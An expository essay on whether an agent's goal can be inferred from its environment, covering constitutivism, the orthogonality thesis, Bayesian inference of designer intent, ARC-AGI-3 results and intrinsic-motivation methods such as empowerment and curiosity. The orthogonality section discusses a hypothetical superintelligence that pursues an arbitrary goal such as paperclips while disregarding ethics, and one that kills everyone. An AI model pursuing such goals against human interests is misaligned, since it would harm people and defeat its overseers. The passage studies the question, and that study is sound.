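Constitutivists hold that certain aims or standards are part of what an activity is, so that anyone who engages in it has them. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) begins with the example of chess. On this view, you aren't playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent. This aim also sets a standard for moves, because the correct move is the one most likely to achieve checkmate.

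Christine Korsgaard and J. David Velleman apply the same pattern to action in general. Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself, which roughly means becoming a single, unified agent through one's choices. Velleman holds that action aims at intelligibility, which roughly means doing what makes sense to oneself. On either view, anyone who acts already has the aim.

Constitutivism is attractive because it would stop a regress. The usual answer to why anyone should follow a norm cites another norm, which can be questioned in turn. If a norm is built into acting, the question of whether to follow it no longer seems to arise. Constitutivism would also bridge Hume's gap by deriving what an agent ought to do from what it is. And it would let someone who has only the rules of an environment infer something about an agent's aim. The rules list actions, so something acts there, and whatever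 acts would have at least the aim that belongs to acting.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, attacks the step from chess to agency. Silverstein retells the argument with a building that is about to collapse during a chess game. Advancing your rook may be the correct chess move, but you should get out. The standards of chess matter to you only if you have a reason to play, and chess itself doesn't give you that reason. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aim that agency is supposed to involve. When told that it can't be an agent unless it aims at self-constitution, the shmagent replies that it doesn't mind not being one. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, makes the point with "shmess", a game almost identical to chess. Someone deciding which of the two to play needs a reason to stick to the rules of chess.

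According to Enoch, constitutivists can establish only that if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to do what agency requires. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), he adds that aims built into agency may be as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have.

Ferrero answers that the comparison with chess fails in two respects. First, agency has what he calls the largest jurisdiction. Playing chess and giving it up are both exercises of agency, whereas most of what people do is not chess. Second, agency is closed under reflection. A chess player can step away from the board and ask whether to go on without making a move in the game, but nobody can step away from agency to ask whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons is what agents do. A shmagent who argues with a philosopher is asking for reasons, and so is already exercising agency. Ferrero also warns that Enoch's objection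 can be repeated endlessly, since for any wider activity that includes both agents and shmagents, one can imagine a creature indifferent to that as well.

Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but he thinks the case shouldn't rest on inescapability. He points out that people escape agency every night when they fall asleep. Leaving agency on purpose does require an action, but he also has to do something in his office before he can leave it, and that doesn't make his office inescapable. His own defence is that reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view, so there is no question left to answer outside it.

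Leffler quotes another objection from Enoch's second paper, which again rests on Hume's gap. It doesn't follow from the fact that people do something, or even that they can't help doing it, that they should do it. Ferrero replies that he uses inescapability only to disarm the shmagent's question, and that constitutivists can explain the authority of norms by other means. Leffler considers this reply fair within its limits, but argues that sophisticated shmagents could have practical reasons of their own, which would revive the problem.

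Ferrero seems to be right that agency is unlike chess, since nobody can deliberate about it from outside. But this gives little help to someone who wants to infer an objective from an environment. Ferrero expressly leaves aside whether any substantive norm follows from the nature of agency, and he reports that other critics think its built-in features are too thin for that. The corridor example supports their view. An agent that goes left because it wants to be in cell 1 is just as unified as one that goes right because it wants to be in cell 5, and its behaviour makes just as much sense to it. Any aim the two share simply because they act doesn't favour either end of the corridor.

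Ferrero and reinforcement learning researchers also use the word "agent" differently. Ferrero's agents guide their conduct by the reasons they appreciate, and ask one another for reasons. In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that selects actions, so a program that has learned to go left can be an agent without being able to ask why. The constitutivist argument might not apply to such a program at all.

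### Whether an able reasoner would find out what to pursue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis puts a version of this dispute at the centre of arguments about AI. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports the thesis as the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Intelligence here is the ability to attain goals, whatever they are. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

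*Orthogonality*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the orthogonality thesis. In its example, someone who badly needs to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family works out how to make them efficiently, and keeps making them even if cubes are boring. If the same calculations were connected directly to a mind's actions, with no family and no payment, that mind would make cubes for their own sake and be just as good at it. It could learn ethics well enough to ace a written exam and still go on making cubes.

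This argument also compares two minds that share an ability but want different things. It shows at most that such minds are possible. The supplement adds that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with a particular goal.

Opponents of the orthogonality thesis doubt that ability and goals are so independent. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to as well, and it would then see that paperclips are not worth a single-minded effort. Peter Railton cites findings such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove the ethical capacity from a very able system without damaging its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim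 that every possible superintelligence would be moral, and Dung accepts that Railton's suggestion is strictly compatible with the thesis. But if the suggestion is right, dangerous combinations of ability and goals are unlikely.

Dung replies that these arguments concern the ability to reason about morality, whereas the thesis concerns what an agent wants. A paperclip maximiser might be able to revise its goal but have no motive to, since a revised goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips. People do revise their final goals, but Dung suggests that the human counterpart of an AI's final goal may be a basic drive such as hunger, which people don't revise, or that humans and AI systems differ in this respect. The comparison with hunger is weak because it limits "final goal" to a few drives and leaves out the loyalties and ambitions that people give up after reflection.

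Olle Häggström constructs a different objection from three views in moral philosophy: that there are objective moral truths, that people can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence would know what is right and be moved to do it. The premises are respectable. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation, while 45% leaned the other way.

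Dung answers that the link is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Philosophers who accept it can grant that someone could write excellent ethics papers and feel no pull to behave well, but they deny that this person sincerely judges that she ought to. On their view, a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone would not have been making genuine moral judgements, but it would be no less dangerous for that. An opponent could still say that a mind incapable of moral judgement has a gap in its understanding, and so isn't superior to humans in every respect. But the gap would matter only if it made the mind worse at getting what it wants.

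Dung similarly requires opponents to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Railton's suggestion comes closest to showing this, but it would need evidence that systems without ethical sensitivity are also worse at other things.

The case for the thesis is also incomplete. Dung points out that developers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, including pointless ones, as when a program circles endlessly in a video game to collect points. He leaves open whether systems trained on such different rewards can also learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems, and whether the argument applies to systems trained by other methods.

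Even if the opponents won, that wouldn't show which corridor an agent is in, since both have the same rules. The agent might work out by reasoning alone that it should avoid a fire door, but not which end of the corridor its designer meant to reward.

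## The case that a designed environment shows its purpose

People are good at guessing what a designer meant. Someone who starts an unfamiliar video game without a manual is usually playing it roughly as its maker intended within a few minutes. Players can do this because they assume somebody made the game for people to play, and they ask what that person would have wanted them to do. An inference that works this often needs an explanation, even if it fails in the corridor example.

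### Rules as evidence about a designer

The explanation is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of some evidence. For a player who knows the rules and wants to know the goal, it says that

P(goal | rules) ∝ P(rules | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the player assigns to the goal before looking at the rules. P(rules | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a designer with this goal would produce these rules. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The player multiplies the two numbers for each candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

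Suppose half of all games are about reaching an exit, and designers put a locked door and a key in 80% of those games and 10% of the others. Out of 200 games, 80 exit games and 10 others then have the door and key. A player who finds them is in one of those 90 games, so the probability that the goal is to reach the exit rises from 50% to 89%. The result also depends on the prior probability. If only one game in ten were about reaching an exit, the same clue would raise the probability from 10% to 47%.

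An environment's rules are evidence of its goal only if the choice of rules depended on the goal, or the choice of goal depended on the rules. An engineer who wants a robot at the left end of a corridor and one who wants it at the right end would build the same corridor, so its rules don't change the odds between the two goals. Similarly, water cuts a natural cave without any goal, so a visitor can learn how every passage connects without finding evidence that she is supposed to reach the bottom. If someone later picks that cave for a treasure hunt, the passages become evidence, because the organiser chose a cave and a hiding place that would go well together. Playtesting can create this dependence as well as a designer can. A studio that drops every prototype whose aim testers can't find will end up with games whose aims are easy to find, even if nobody planned the clues.

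Additional clues can strengthen an inference, though sometimes by less than one would expect. Suppose that guards block the way in 90% of exit games and 30% of other games. If designers decide about guards and keys separately, a player who sees both can multiply the even starting odds of an exit game by 8 for the key and by 3 for the guard, which gives odds of 24 to 1, or a probability of 96%. But if every designer who includes a key also includes a guard, a player who has seen the key learns nothing more from the guard, and the probability stays at 89%.

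Even a strong clue may not separate a goal from its opposite. Suppose that in 2% of all games the player has to stay inside for as long as possible, and that designers of those games also use a locked door and key 80% of the time. Before the player sees the door and key, the probabilities of an exit game and a staying game are 50% and 2%. Afterwards they are 89% and about 3.6%, so the ratio is still 25 to 1. The door and key make unrelated goals much less likely, but the player favours leaving over staying only because she knows from other games that staying games are rare. She may also suspect that designers of staying games have less use for a key, which would help her, but that too is knowledge about designers.

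### Clues in the layout

Obstacles, the most familiar clue, usually lie between the player and something the designer expects the player to want, so if spikes surround only one corner of a map, most players will investigate that corner. A limited supply of an item, such as ten arrows, suggests that the player will need it, since a designer has little reason to limit something useless. A counter on the screen shows that the designer thought the quantity was worth tracking.

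These clues direct attention to part of the game but don't show what to do about it. Spikes may protect a treasure or fence off a trap. Players try to collect cards in some card games and get rid of them in others. A player who sees a counter still has to know whether a high number is good, as with the golf scorecards.

Rising difficulty is a better clue because it can distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose a game consists of ten mazes in a fixed order, each with a longer and more complicated way out than the last. The mazes get harder for a player who wants to get out but, if anything, easier for one who wants to stay inside, since that player becomes less likely to leave by accident. Designers normally put easy levels first, so the order is evidence that the goal is to get out.

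Players can also ask whether a candidate goal would be trivial. Anyone can stay in a maze forever by standing still, and few people would design a game around that.

A reader who has only the rules can use both of these clues, but must also assume that the designer wanted a challenge that starts gently. That assumption is safe for people who make games for entertainment, but much less safe for a warehouse or a market, where whoever made the rules may have wanted the task to be as easy as possible.

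### Whether the stopping rule gives away the winner

A more ambitious argument is that a game's aim can be inferred from how it ends. Recreational games tend to stop as soon as somebody wins. Someone with the complete tree of possible plays could work out the conditions under which play stops, and these would be the victory conditions.

Connect Four illustrates this argument. Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid, and play stops when four discs of one colour form a line or when the grid is full. Someone who compared final positions with all the others would find that, apart from full grids, every final position contains a line of four and no other position does. A computer could find the same pattern by learning to sort positions into the two groups. Players could be trying to do many things with coloured discs, so using the stopping rule to identify a line of four as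 the event that matters is a substantial inference from the rules alone.

However, the rules don't determine whether the player who completes the line wins or loses. People can also play Connect Four so that four in a row loses, and the game still ends at the same positions. The same is true of the pile of counters and wild tic-tac-toe. In all these games, the stopping rule narrows the goal to two candidates, which often require different moves.

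The player who ends a game usually wins it, but Jenga is a well-known exception. Its players take turns pulling wooden blocks out of a tower and stacking them on top, and whoever brings the tower down loses. Asking about triviality leads to the right objective for Jenga, since anyone can knock over a tower, but it doesn't settle the objective for the pile of counters, because both versions are worth playing.

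Many activities, like the walk in the corridor, also stop for reasons unrelated to success. A basketball game stops when the clock runs out, and someone who knew only how long it lasted could not tell that the players were trying to score baskets. A night watchman's patrol may have no stopping rule, even though whoever ordered it had a purpose.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a large test of whether people and AI models can find a goal that nobody has told them. It is a set of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or undoes the last move, and then sees the new grid. The player gets no instructions. The designers could not use numbers, letters, recognisable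 pictures or conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid any similarity to existing games.

Players do get feedback, because when they meet a level's winning condition, the level ends and the next one begins. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is a tutorial easy enough that a player pressing keys at random will sometimes complete it. In the game ls20, the chance is 1 in 355. The prompt for AI models also includes the words "Your goal is to win", so the model knows there is something to win and can treat a completed level as a success. A Connect Four player who knew only the stopping rule would lack this information. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey of the benchmark series, describes the agents as inferring goals "from sparse feedback", which is more accurate than saying they infer them from the environment.

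The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. It calls the final set 100% solvable by humans, meaning only that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games got to the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. In ka59, three of ten players never completed the first level.

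These figures also reflect how the foundation selected the games. If fewer than two people could finish a game, the foundation sent it back to its developer, who could watch replays to see where players got stuck. At least some people can therefore find the goals of the games that remain. As the playtesting argument above explains, this makes the games' rules better evidence of their goals. People may do worse in environments that nobody has tested this way.

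The best AI model scored 0.50% at release in March 2026. The score depends on efficiency as well as completion, so it is not the share of games completed. For each completed level, the foundation divides a typical person's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level.

Later scores come from two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

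| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | official setup at release |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
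| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

The two September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores with no stated harness are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to its Provider Adapter score. The November scores are therefore probably not comparable with 62.7%. News reports made a similar mistake in September when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The technology news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures came from different harnesses.

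The choice of harness affects what a low score means. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, which gave it no extra information about any game's goal. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol could complete all six levels of one game if it retained its reasoning, whereas no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. A person who forgot each idea after trying it would also do badly, so the low scores don't show that the models were unable to guess goals.

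By September, the model Astra, running in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median human to find and reach these goals on 96% of levels. This strongly supports the practical claim that a capable player can discover the purpose of an unfamiliar game. But most of the score comes from levels that players reach only after they have seen what winning looks like. In a game with five levels, for example, the first level counts for only one fifteenth of the score.

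A completed level does not prove that the player inferred its goal from the layout, because a program can complete levels without identifying the goal. The winning entry in the foundation's preview competition in the summer of 2025 scored 12.58% by learning to predict which actions would change the picture, then exploring as widely as it could to improve its chance of reaching a win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that kept track of the states it had visited and searched systematically from there. It did much better than the language models of the time.

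In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people find the goals. They paid people to say what they were thinking as they played the public games, and analysed 144 successful runs by 64 players. In 37 of the runs, the player compared something in the game to something outside it. One player of bp35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the game didn't respond that way. AI agents also made comparisons, likening one game to peg solitaire. Such an analogy can supply a goal as well as rules. In peg solitaire the player tries to finish with only one peg, and the rule that pegs jump over each other doesn't imply that goal.

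Some players guessed a goal before reaching it. In tu93, which resembles a maze, one player identified a green endpoint as the goal before the 14th action and reached it on the 23rd. The designers had excluded pictures of keys and the use of green for "go", but they couldn't remove people's knowledge that mazes usually have an end to reach.

Liu and colleagues found that players rarely discovered a game mechanism before it first occurred. This happened in only 57 (4%) of the 1,425 cases in which the researchers could time both events. The figure suggests that people learn the games mainly by seeing what happens, but it doesn't measure how well they guess goals, because many of the mechanisms are things like rules of movement. The researchers also recorded 57 occasions on which a player did not know a level's goal. On 36 of them, the player had one or more candidates in mind and could use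 feedback from the game to choose between them. The data covers only successful runs, so it leaves out players who settled on a wrong goal and never recovered.

### The same game with different pictures

An older experiment shows how much players depend on appearances. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a browser game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door, which ends the game. They then made versions that looked different but had the same structure, reward and shortest route. They recruited 120 people for each version and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, without telling them the goal.

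| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked at once | 20 | 40 |

The rules were the same in all five versions, so someone who worked out the goal from the rules alone would have no reason to be slower in one than in another. Some of the delay had nothing to do with the goal, because a player who can't recognise a ladder also takes longer to learn how to climb. The order in which players reached the key and the door is more specific evidence. Players needed the key to finish, and nearly everyone reached it before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

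Misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did. The Bayesian account predicts this because a convention is evidence only as long as designers follow it. When a designer does the opposite, players who rely on the convention do worse than players with no expectations. A curiosity-driven learning program, which had no such expectations, took about four million actions to solve a simpler game whether or not the pictures were familiar.

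Players could tell from the instruction to finish the game that their goal was to reach its ending, but they had to discover where the ending was.

### One environment with two hidden goals

Players in these experiments could draw on the rules, conventions and feedback. An experiment could separate these three by using a single environment with two hidden winning conditions.

Suppose a maze has one exit, and each attempt ends when the player reaches the exit or has made 50 moves. In version A, players win if they get out. In version B, they win if they are still inside after 50 moves. The experimenters give everyone the complete rules and as much practice as they want, so that nobody makes a mistake because they don't understand how the maze works. The screen looks the same after either ending, and at this stage nobody finds out whether they have won. The players then write down what they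 think the goal is.

If 95 out of 100 players in each group write that the goal is to get out, 95% are right in version A and 5% in version B. The average is 50%, the limit for any method that uses only the rules, as with the two corridors. The gap between 95% and 5% shows how strongly players rely on the convention that the goal of a maze is to get out. An experimenter who tested only version A would see 95% of players get the goal right and might well conclude that they inferred it from the rules.

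Next, the experimenters start telling players after each attempt whether they won. If the players in version B soon learn to stay inside, feedback must be the reason, since nothing else has changed. The number of attempts they need measures how much feedback it takes to overcome the convention.

The wording of the instructions also matters. "Try to win" favours neither version, but "finish the maze" would reveal the answer to players in version A and mislead those in version B.

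ARC-AGI-3 is unlikely to include pairs like this because its designers wanted every game to be new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Two mazes with identical rules would probably fail this test, since their solutions could share a model of the maze. The test makes sense for a benchmark of adaptation to novelty, but it means that a model with a perfect score might still, before any feedback, choose the wrong goal in a reversed version of every game in the set.

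## The case that dynamics alone can supply an objective

A program in an unfamiliar maze can compute its own objective, such as reaching places from which it could go almost anywhere, without guessing what the maze's designer wanted. This is the idea behind intrinsic motivation. If one formula for computing such objectives worked in every environment, anyone who knew an environment's dynamics could derive an objective from them.

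Part of the appeal is biological. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that nature does not define a reward function for living things, so evolution must have produced some preferences. The research programmes differ over what those preferences might be.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for a measure of how good a situation is that would apply to every species. They noticed that animals strive for dominance, people strive for money, and players of the board game Othello do better, other things being equal, in positions that give them more moves. All of these let an agent do more things later. Their measure, empowerment, is the maximum information that an agent's next n actions can carry about what its sensor will read afterwards:

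E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading that follows it. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits that someone who sees the reading learns about the actions. It depends on how often the agent uses each sequence, so empowerment is defined as its maximum over all ways of choosing sequences. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero.

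The formula is much simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result. Suppose the agent can bring about k different readings. If it picks one sequence for each reading and chooses among those sequences with equal probability, the reading identifies the chosen sequence and so conveys log₂ k bits, the most that k readings can convey. If the sensor reports the agent's position, empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach.

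Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor can stay where it is as well as move left or right. From cell 3, it can end up in any of the five cells after two actions, so its empowerment there is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. From cell 1, it can end up only in cells 1, 2 or 3, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

| Actions ahead (n) | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
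| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

An agent that maximises two-step empowerment therefore goes to the middle and stays there. An agent that looks four steps ahead can reach the whole corridor from any cell, so it has no reason to prefer one cell to another. The preference for the middle also depends on the action set. Without the option to stay, the agent can reach exactly three cells in two moves wherever it starts, so the preference disappears.

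Klyubin and colleagues tested how empowerment changes with the dynamics. On an endless square grid, an agent that can stay or step in four directions can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box. If the box can't move, it blocks some routes, and empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. If the agent can push the box and its sensor detects the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits nearby, because the agent can reach many combinations of its own position and the box's. The formula includes nothing specific to boxes, so this is good evidence that one measure can pick out different places in different environments without adjustment, although a place with many options may still be irrelevant to the task.

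### Curiosity

In this field, curiosity usually means a reward for prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of the model's error. As the model improves, the agent gets less and less reward in familiar places, so it moves on to places it can't yet predict.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two mazes, and two simulated robotics tasks. They used the games' own scores only to see how well the agents had done.

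The experiments also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the objective. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of one point for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, losing a life has no special status, and a curious agent avoids it only if what follows is dull. What follows is usually dull, because the game returns to an opening that the agent has seen many times.

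The best version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. It computed its prediction errors on features learned by guessing which action had led from one screen to the next. A simpler version, which used the output of a fixed random network as its features, beat random play in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., a version that gathered much more experience in parallel discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

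Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because designers arrange challenges to lead players through a game, so a player who keeps looking for something new tends to make progress. In Breakout, each brick the ball removes makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, and the score rises as a by-product. But this explanation relies on the designer as much as on the dynamics, so the results also support the view that designed environments show their purpose.

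The exceptions fit the explanation. Curious agents did worse than random play in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The researchers say this happens when the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or when the agent explores badly. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator, though players score in Pong by getting the ball past the opponent. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking, but it was free to walk in any direction, whereas the task's reward measured progress along a track.

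The agents never saw the score, so reversing it would not have changed how they played. The agent that beat random play in 75% of the Atari games would then have done worse than random play in those games.

Random noise causes a different failure. If an event is truly random, the model can never learn to predict it, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for seeing it. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward for reaching the last one. An agent with only that reward never reached the last room, while an agent that was also curious usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The curious agents learned far more slowly, although some still eventually reached the last room.

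Later methods try to separate noise from things worth learning. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a reward for learning progress, since predictions of a random screen never improve. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for reaching states from which its later states are hard to predict. It uses learned representations that drop pure noise, and reports that a noisy television made no difference to the agent. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several curiosity rewards on a grid where half the cells show fixed patterns and the other half show random ones. Its main measure of success is how well the agent's model predicts the fixed half. That measure is sensible, but it reflects a decision that the agent should care about learnable patterns.

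### Skills and expected observations

In skill discovery, an agent learns a set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart. At the start of each attempt, the agent draws a random number, and its policy may depend on that number. A second program, the classifier, predicts the number from where the agent goes. The agent's reward is higher when the classifier succeeds, so the agent learns a distinctive behaviour, called a skill, for each number.

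With five numbers in the corridor, an agent could score perfectly by ending up in a different cell for each number. It would then have learned the best policies for the left and right corridors, but nothing in the reward would favour one over the other. With only two numbers, it could score just as well by stopping in cells 2 and 4 and never learn to reach either end.

Skill discovery is closely related to empowerment. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that the variety of skills an agent can carry out from a state gives a lower bound on its empowerment there. They use this bound to train two policies together. One learns skills, which provide an estimate of each state's empowerment, and the other learns to reach states where that estimate is high.

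Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, represents an agent's preferences as a prior in its model of the world. The prior gives a probability for each observation the agent might make, and the agent acts so that its observations match it. An animal whose prior gives a high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees will act to stay warm, because being cold would be surprising, where surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability.

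Suppose the prior in the corridor assigns a probability of 96% to observing cell 1 and 1% to each of the other four cells. The surprise is about 0.06 bits in cell 1 and 6.64 bits anywhere else, so the agent goes left. If the 96% is on cell 5 instead, the agent goes right, although the cells, moves and walls are the same. A prior that assigns equal probability to all five cells expresses no preference among them. The full theory also gives the agent a reason to gather information about things it can't observe directly, but the agent's preferences still come from the prior.

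An agent could instead learn the prior from its own past observations, so that it expects and seeks whatever is familiar. Mohamed and colleagues describe work in which agents reduce surprise by keeping their surroundings stable or building an orderly niche. Critics object that the least surprising place would be a dark, silent room. The usual answer is that animals don't expect to live in dark rooms, but this answer puts their preferences back into the prior.

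### Who chooses the drive

Once someone has fixed a formula, the dynamics or the agent's experience can determine the rewards. The main objection is that the dynamics do not determine which formula to use. Curiosity rewards an agent for prediction errors, while surprise minimisation penalises it for them. Both can use the same model and experience, but their objectives are opposite, much like those of normal and misère play. One could also minimise empowerment, which would send the corridor agent to a wall. *Agent-centric learning* (2025), which criticises intrinsic motivation on other grounds, notes that an agent of this kind still maximises a single number that replaces or supplements the external reward. Someone still had to decide that more of this number is better.

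A formula such as empowerment also has settings, the most important of which is the sensor. Suppose the corridor agent's sensor detects only whether it is in cell 5. Its one-step empowerment is then one bit in cells 4 and 5, where its next action determines the reading, and zero in the other three cells. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore goes right, but it would go left if the sensor detected cell 1 instead.

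Researchers openly choose what an empowered agent seeks to control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines the sensor as what selects the parts of its future state an agent seeks to control. Ji and colleagues trained empowered agents in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which players gather resources, craft tools and fight enemies. Early in training, without being given a task, the agents built houses at night, when enemies appear, and learned to make and use tools. But the researchers had defined empowerment over the agent's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because control over those would include skills such as making oneself less healthy. They wanted some kinds of control and not others, and could not have derived that preference from the game's dynamics.

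Defenders can reply that an animal's sensors are part of its body, so nobody has to choose them. This is a fair point about animals, and for a machine with fixed sensors one could use all their readings. Ji and colleagues explain that this may not be enough, because an agent can then gain empowerment by disturbing variables that it controls but that don't matter.

These drives don't recover the designer's goal either, since each cell has the same empowerment in the left corridor as in the right one. An agent that maximises two-step empowerment starts in the middle, stays there for all ten steps and scores nothing in either corridor, while an agent that always goes left averages 4.5 over the two. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) quotes an earlier remark that explains this result, which is that an empowered agent calculates how it could affect the world but doesn't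 carry out that potential. A curious agent does no better for long, since it soon learns every move in the corridor and then has no reason to prefer any cell.

### Preparing for a task that is not yet known

The title *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* limits the claim. Klyubin and colleagues recommend seeking status, money and control as a rule of thumb for someone who doesn't know what to do. On this reading, empowerment prepares an agent for an objective that will arrive later, so it is not a flaw that the agent in the middle of the corridor has achieved nothing yet.

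The corridor shows when this works. Suppose the agent learns after two moves which end carries the reward, and only the remaining eight moves count. If it starts those eight moves from the middle, it collects seven points whichever end has the reward. If it starts from cell 1, it collects eight points when the reward is at the left end and five when it is at the right, an average of 6.5. Waiting in the middle is slightly better on average and much safer.

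But waiting loses points if all ten moves count. An agent that goes left at once, and crosses the corridor if that turns out to be wrong, gets nine points or five. It averages seven, the same as the agent that waits. If the agents learn the objective after four moves instead of two, the one that guessed averages six points and the one that waited gets five. The value of keeping options open therefore depends on when the agent will learn its objective and what it loses in the meantime. Theorems about how often keeping options open is better also need assumptions about which objectives are likely.

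Having many options also doesn't guarantee that an agent has the right ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures empowerment in bits, so it can be compared with goal entropy, the log₂ N bits needed to identify one of N equally likely goals. The corridor has two possible goals, so its goal entropy is one bit. An agent in cell 1 can't reach cell 5 in two moves, even though its two-step empowerment is 1.58 bits.

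Recent experiments give the reply its best support. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards within the same learning system. Each reward guided an agent's exploration, and the agent used what it saw to train a world model, a learned simulation in which it could practise. The researchers tested how useful each world model was for tasks that played no part in the exploration.

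On 25 simulated movement tasks, many of the agents that had first explored without any task did as well as agents trained on the task itself. In one group of tasks, a simulated two-legged body must stand, walk or run. The body and physics are the same in all three, and only the reward differs. Some of the agents' world models supported all three objectives about as well as task-directed training did. An agent can therefore learn a great deal from dynamics that is useful for several objectives.

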